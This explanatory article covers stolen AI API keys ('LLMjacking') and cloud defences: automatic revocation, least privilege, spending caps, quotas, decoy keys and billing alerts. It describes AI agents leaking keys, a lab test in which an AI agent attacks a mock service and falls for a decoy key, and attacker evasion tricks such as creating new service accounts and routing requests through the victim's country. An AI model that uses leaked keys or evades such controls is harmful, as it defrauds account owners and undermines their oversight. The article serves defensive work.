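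Websites are harder to cover. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) reports that a large-scale search of live web pages found 1,748 working keys to 14 popular services. A browser has to download a page's code to display the page, so a key in that code is public even if the company's repository is private. Thieves may not have found all 1,748 keys.

AI agents can leak keys too, because an agent that sees a key may repeat it in an answer or a log. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues that a key should never enter the text a model reads, and evaluates a design in which a separate vault handles the keys. An intruder who takes over an agent built this way can't copy the key, but may still be able to make requests through the vault until someone stops the agent.

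### Making a leaked key useless

Owners are often slow to revoke leaked keys. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* cites research by Meli and colleagues, who found that many secrets in public GitHub repositories still worked long after developers had uploaded them. Automatic revocation removes this delay. According to *Keys on Doormats*, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure respond to publicly exposed keys by disabling them, notifying the owners, or both. Disabling a key also stops any product that depends on it, so a provider has a reason to warn the owner first. Scanning for publicly exposed keys also can't detect one that a thief copied from a developer's laptop.

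A short-lived credential expires even if nobody notices it was stolen. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes intruders who got into a company's systems in late 2025 using AWS (Amazon's cloud service) keys that investigators suspect had leaked in 2022. Keys that expired after an hour would have been useless by then. But an automated attack can do a lot in an hour, and a thief who controls the program that requests the credentials can obtain new ones. In another case, intruders exploited the trust between a release pipeline and a cloud platform to get from a developer's computer to full control of the cloud account.

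Least privilege means giving each credential only the permissions it needs. Dan Moore of the login software company FusionAuth recommends granting access to only one model, perhaps for a limited time, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*. Infor.pl reports that Google's researchers advise companies to issue separate keys for different models and environments, so that a key for a simple tool can't run the most expensive models. A thief can still run the model the key is for. A thief who has stolen a cloud identity may also be able to give himself more permissions, as the intruder in CrowdStrike's May 2026 case did.

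A company can set organisation-wide rules that block the AI services, models and regions it doesn't use. (A region is a group of data centres, and an intruder may choose one that the company never checks.) If only a few central administrators can change the rules, an intruder who controls a single project can't switch the blocked services on. This is easy for a company that uses no AI. Where many teams try out new models, somebody has to approve each exception, and an intruder can still use the models the company allows.

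### A decoy key on GitHub

Most of this advice rests on the experience of people who investigate break-ins. Decoy keys, which researchers leak on purpose, provide some measurements.

On June 25, 2024, the security company Permiso put a working AWS key in a file on GitHub. The key gave access to AI models on Amazon Bedrock. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that strangers first tried to use the account within minutes. Heavy use began about 40 days later, when the account processed more than 75,000 prompts in two days.

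AWS detected the leak and warned Permiso the same day, but did not apply its quarantine policy, a set of restrictions for compromised keys, until August 1. The heavy use seems to have started around August 4, forty days after June 25. The quarantine was already in place by then, so it apparently didn't stop the key from running models. AWS replied that its services had worked as designed and that the researchers had deliberately ignored security best practices. That is fair, since an owner who acted on the warning would have revoked the key in June.

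The experiment involved only one key, so it can't establish a typical delay. Heavy use may also start sooner than it did in 2024, because resellers now need a steady supply of new keys. But the experiment suggests that a company has very little time before somebody tests a leaked key.

Companies can also plant decoy keys to catch intruders. A decoy key has no legitimate users, so any use of it is suspicious. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which an AI agent attacks a mock service through a debugging page. The test compares a page that leaks the real key, one that returns an error, and one that supplies a decoy. If the agent uses the decoy, the system automatically cuts it off for 15 minutes. The defence only works if the intruder uses the decoy, which may never happen if a real key is easier to find.

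### How late billing data arrives

A company that relies on billing data to detect stolen AI use will find out late. AWS updates the data in its budgeting tool up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours after the previous update, and warns that spending may pass a customer's threshold before the alert goes out. On Google's cloud, actual costs usually appear within a day but can take more than 24 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. Azure's billing exports usually update daily, according to Cloudaware's *Data Health & Freshness*.

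Budget alerts have other gaps. AWS sends an alert about actual spending only once per budget period. If ordinary use passes a monthly threshold on the 20th, a theft on the 25th won't trigger that alert again. AWS can also warn of forecast overspending, but it needs about five weeks of usage data first. If an account had never used AI services, a budget covering only those services would probably lack that history.

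Both companies also look for unusual costs. Google's tool compares each day's AI spending with the project's past pattern and identifies the items responsible for an increase. AWS extended its version in August 2026 to models from other companies that run on Bedrock, such as Claude, according to FinOps Weekly's *AWS Updates 2026-08-27* (2026). Customers don't have to choose a threshold for these tools, but someone still has to respond to the unusual costs they find.

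A hard spending cap automatically blocks further use. Google announced a public preview of such caps on July 28, 2026. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) reports that caps on AI services take effect within minutes. Google can act this quickly because it estimates the cost from list prices instead of waiting for the final bill.

AWS has begun to offer a limited number of customers a spend limit that pauses a whole project. Other customers can set up a budget action, which automatically removes permissions when spending reaches a threshold, but it relies on the same late data as the alerts. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Tokenomics at scale* describes how the software company Jamf built its own real-time spending limits for Bedrock.

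### What a $2,000 cap would save

Suppose a thief spends $100,000 a day at a steady rate, or about $4,170 an hour. If the company relies on an alert, it loses

loss = r × (d + t)

where r is the thief's spending per hour, d is the number of hours before the alert arrives, and t is the number of hours somebody then takes to cut him off. With a hard cap, the company loses

loss = C + r × e

where C is the amount left under the cap when the theft begins, and e is the delay in hours before the provider enforces it. The table assumes that somebody responds to alerts immediately and that the company has not yet used any of its cap.

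| Safeguard | When the spending stops | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Alert after 24 hours | 24 hours | $100,000 |
| Alert after one hour | 1 hour | About $4,170 |
| $2,000 cap with no delay | 29 minutes | $2,000 |
| $2,000 cap with a ten-minute delay | 39 minutes | About $2,700 |

Google's spending caps for its Gemini API have a ten-minute delay. Google charges the customer for any overspending in that time, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*.

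A slow response can cancel out the benefit of a fast alert. If the theft starts at midnight and nobody reads the 1 a.m. alert until 8 a.m., the company loses about $33,300. A cap limits the loss even if nobody has read the alert.

Even a short delay in enforcing a spending cap is expensive if spending is fast enough. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour. At $50,000 an hour, a ten-minute delay would let spending exceed a $2,000 cap by about $8,300.

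Each of Google's caps also covers only one service in one project, and only four services are eligible, including the Gemini API. The caps exclude subscriptions and don't stop servers that are already running. According to @IT, the intruder in Google's September 2026 report ran his AI gateway on Cloud Run, one of the eligible services. He also started several large servers. A cap on Cloud Run could have stopped the gateway but not the servers. An intruder with the right billing permission could also lift a cap, which then stays off for the rest of the month unless somebody raises the amount.

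Quotas, which limit the number of requests in a given time, don't depend on billing data. In CrowdStrike's case, a quota slowed the attack after the first two minutes, Shivam reports in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*. But intruders have got around quotas by creating new service accounts, and the intruder in Google's September case applied for a larger quota. A company should restrict who can request a quota increase and check every unexpected request for one.

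### Caps on a live product

The main objection to a hard cap is that it cuts off paying customers along with the thief. When Google announced billing caps for the Gemini API, one customer complained on its developer forum about the risk of disruption and asked why Google couldn't just charge customers instead. An attacker could also use up the allowance on purpose to shut down a product.

Monthly caps make this problem worse. A company that normally spends $20,000 a month might set its cap at $25,000. A thief who struck on the first of the month could spend almost all of that, and the product would then stop working until somebody lifted the cap or the next month began.

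A separate spending limit for each key reduces the damage. The company could allow each developer's key $50 a day and the key for its live product $1,500 a day, a little over twice the product's average use. A thief with a developer's key could then spend at most $50 a day, and customers wouldn't notice. Theft of the product's key would still interrupt the service, but would cost the company roughly $1,500 if it replaced the key that day.

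An AI gateway can enforce such limits. On Google's cloud, a company can put each product in its own project, so that reaching the cap on a service in one project doesn't stop the other products. For Bedrock, AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock costs* recommends tracking each team's use, giving each team a budget, and having a way to block further use, because alerts alone don't stop spending.

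Limits on individual keys won't stop an intruder who can create more keys or take over the gateway, so a company also needs a cap on total spending, set above the highest level normal use is likely to reach. For development projects and unused services, a very low hard cap seems clearly worthwhile, because an interruption there would do little harm.

### Why stolen use looks legitimate

A provider accepts a request if it comes with a valid key, so a thief's request succeeds and is logged as the owner's. Login records may not reveal the theft either. The security company Blackpanda investigated an attempt to run AI on another company's account and found no record of the intruder logging in or trying to, because the intruder had taken over a session that was already logged in. A criminal marketplace had offered the credential for sale a month earlier.

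The strongest warning sign is the activation of an AI service in an account where nobody used one, which happened in several incidents Mandiant investigated, according to Help Net Security. This is rare in normal business, and a company can quickly check whether it was planned. It also comes before most of the charges. Google's researchers advise companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a serious security incident. A company that already uses the service won't get this warning.

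Intruders also leave traces while they prepare. Red Canary's *Cloud service hijacking* describes intruders who list the models available to an account and then request access to them. Sysdig found that AWS's audit log records attempts to run a model even when they fail, so a test too small to affect the bill can still leave evidence. In Permiso's experiment, the attackers' programs used nine interfaces, most of which people normally reach only through AWS's website. New service accounts and keys are also worth checking, even if their names sound harmless, because one intruder disguised his as a billing tool.

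ITWeb reports that Allan Juma of the security company ESET recommends watching for "impossible travel", when an account is active in places its users could not plausibly be. Access from a country where the account's owner has no staff is another warning sign. But a thief can hide his location by sending requests through a computer in the victim's country.

A change in usage volume is the most obvious sign of stolen AI use, but also one of the hardest to interpret. Sysdig's Crystal Morin told IT Brew that a thief using two billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike, while one who uses much less could go unnoticed. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, two billion tokens a day would cost $20,000.

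Usage spikes can also have innocent causes. No attacker was involved in the accounting agent's $50,000 bill, and a single engineer running a coding agent may use more tokens in a few hours than a team does in a week, according to *Tokenomics at scale*. Because a runaway agent can cost as much as stolen access, pausing the key is often sensible in either case.

Request logs can show what a model was used for. Permiso had turned on logging of prompts and answers, and most of them were sexual roleplay, a small part of it involving children. An insurer would immediately recognise that those requests weren't its own, but a software company might not notice a thief using its key to write code. Full logs can also help a company dispute a bill, but they may contain customers' private information, so they need protection too.

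### What falls to the provider and the customer

According to Infor.pl, Google describes cloud security as a "shared fate" in which Google protects its data centres and customers have to protect their logins and credentials. Providers also control how quickly usage data arrives, whether a cap exists and the default settings for new accounts. A customer can count tokens in its own gateway, but that count misses requests that a thief sends directly to the provider with a stolen key.

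Providers could better protect customers who never change a setting by giving every AI service a low spending cap when somebody first turns it on, and requiring a second login check to raise it. This would delay some legitimate projects by a few minutes, but it would protect customers who don't use AI and are unlikely to have set up alerts for it.

The customer has to decide who may use which models and make sure someone responds to warnings. Juma recommends that security staff review billing data along with the finance department, because security staff are more likely to recognise a sudden increase as a sign of stolen credentials. After a leak, customers also have to remove any accounts the intruder created and check that the old key no longer works. LiteLLM skipped that check in May, and its master key still worked in October.
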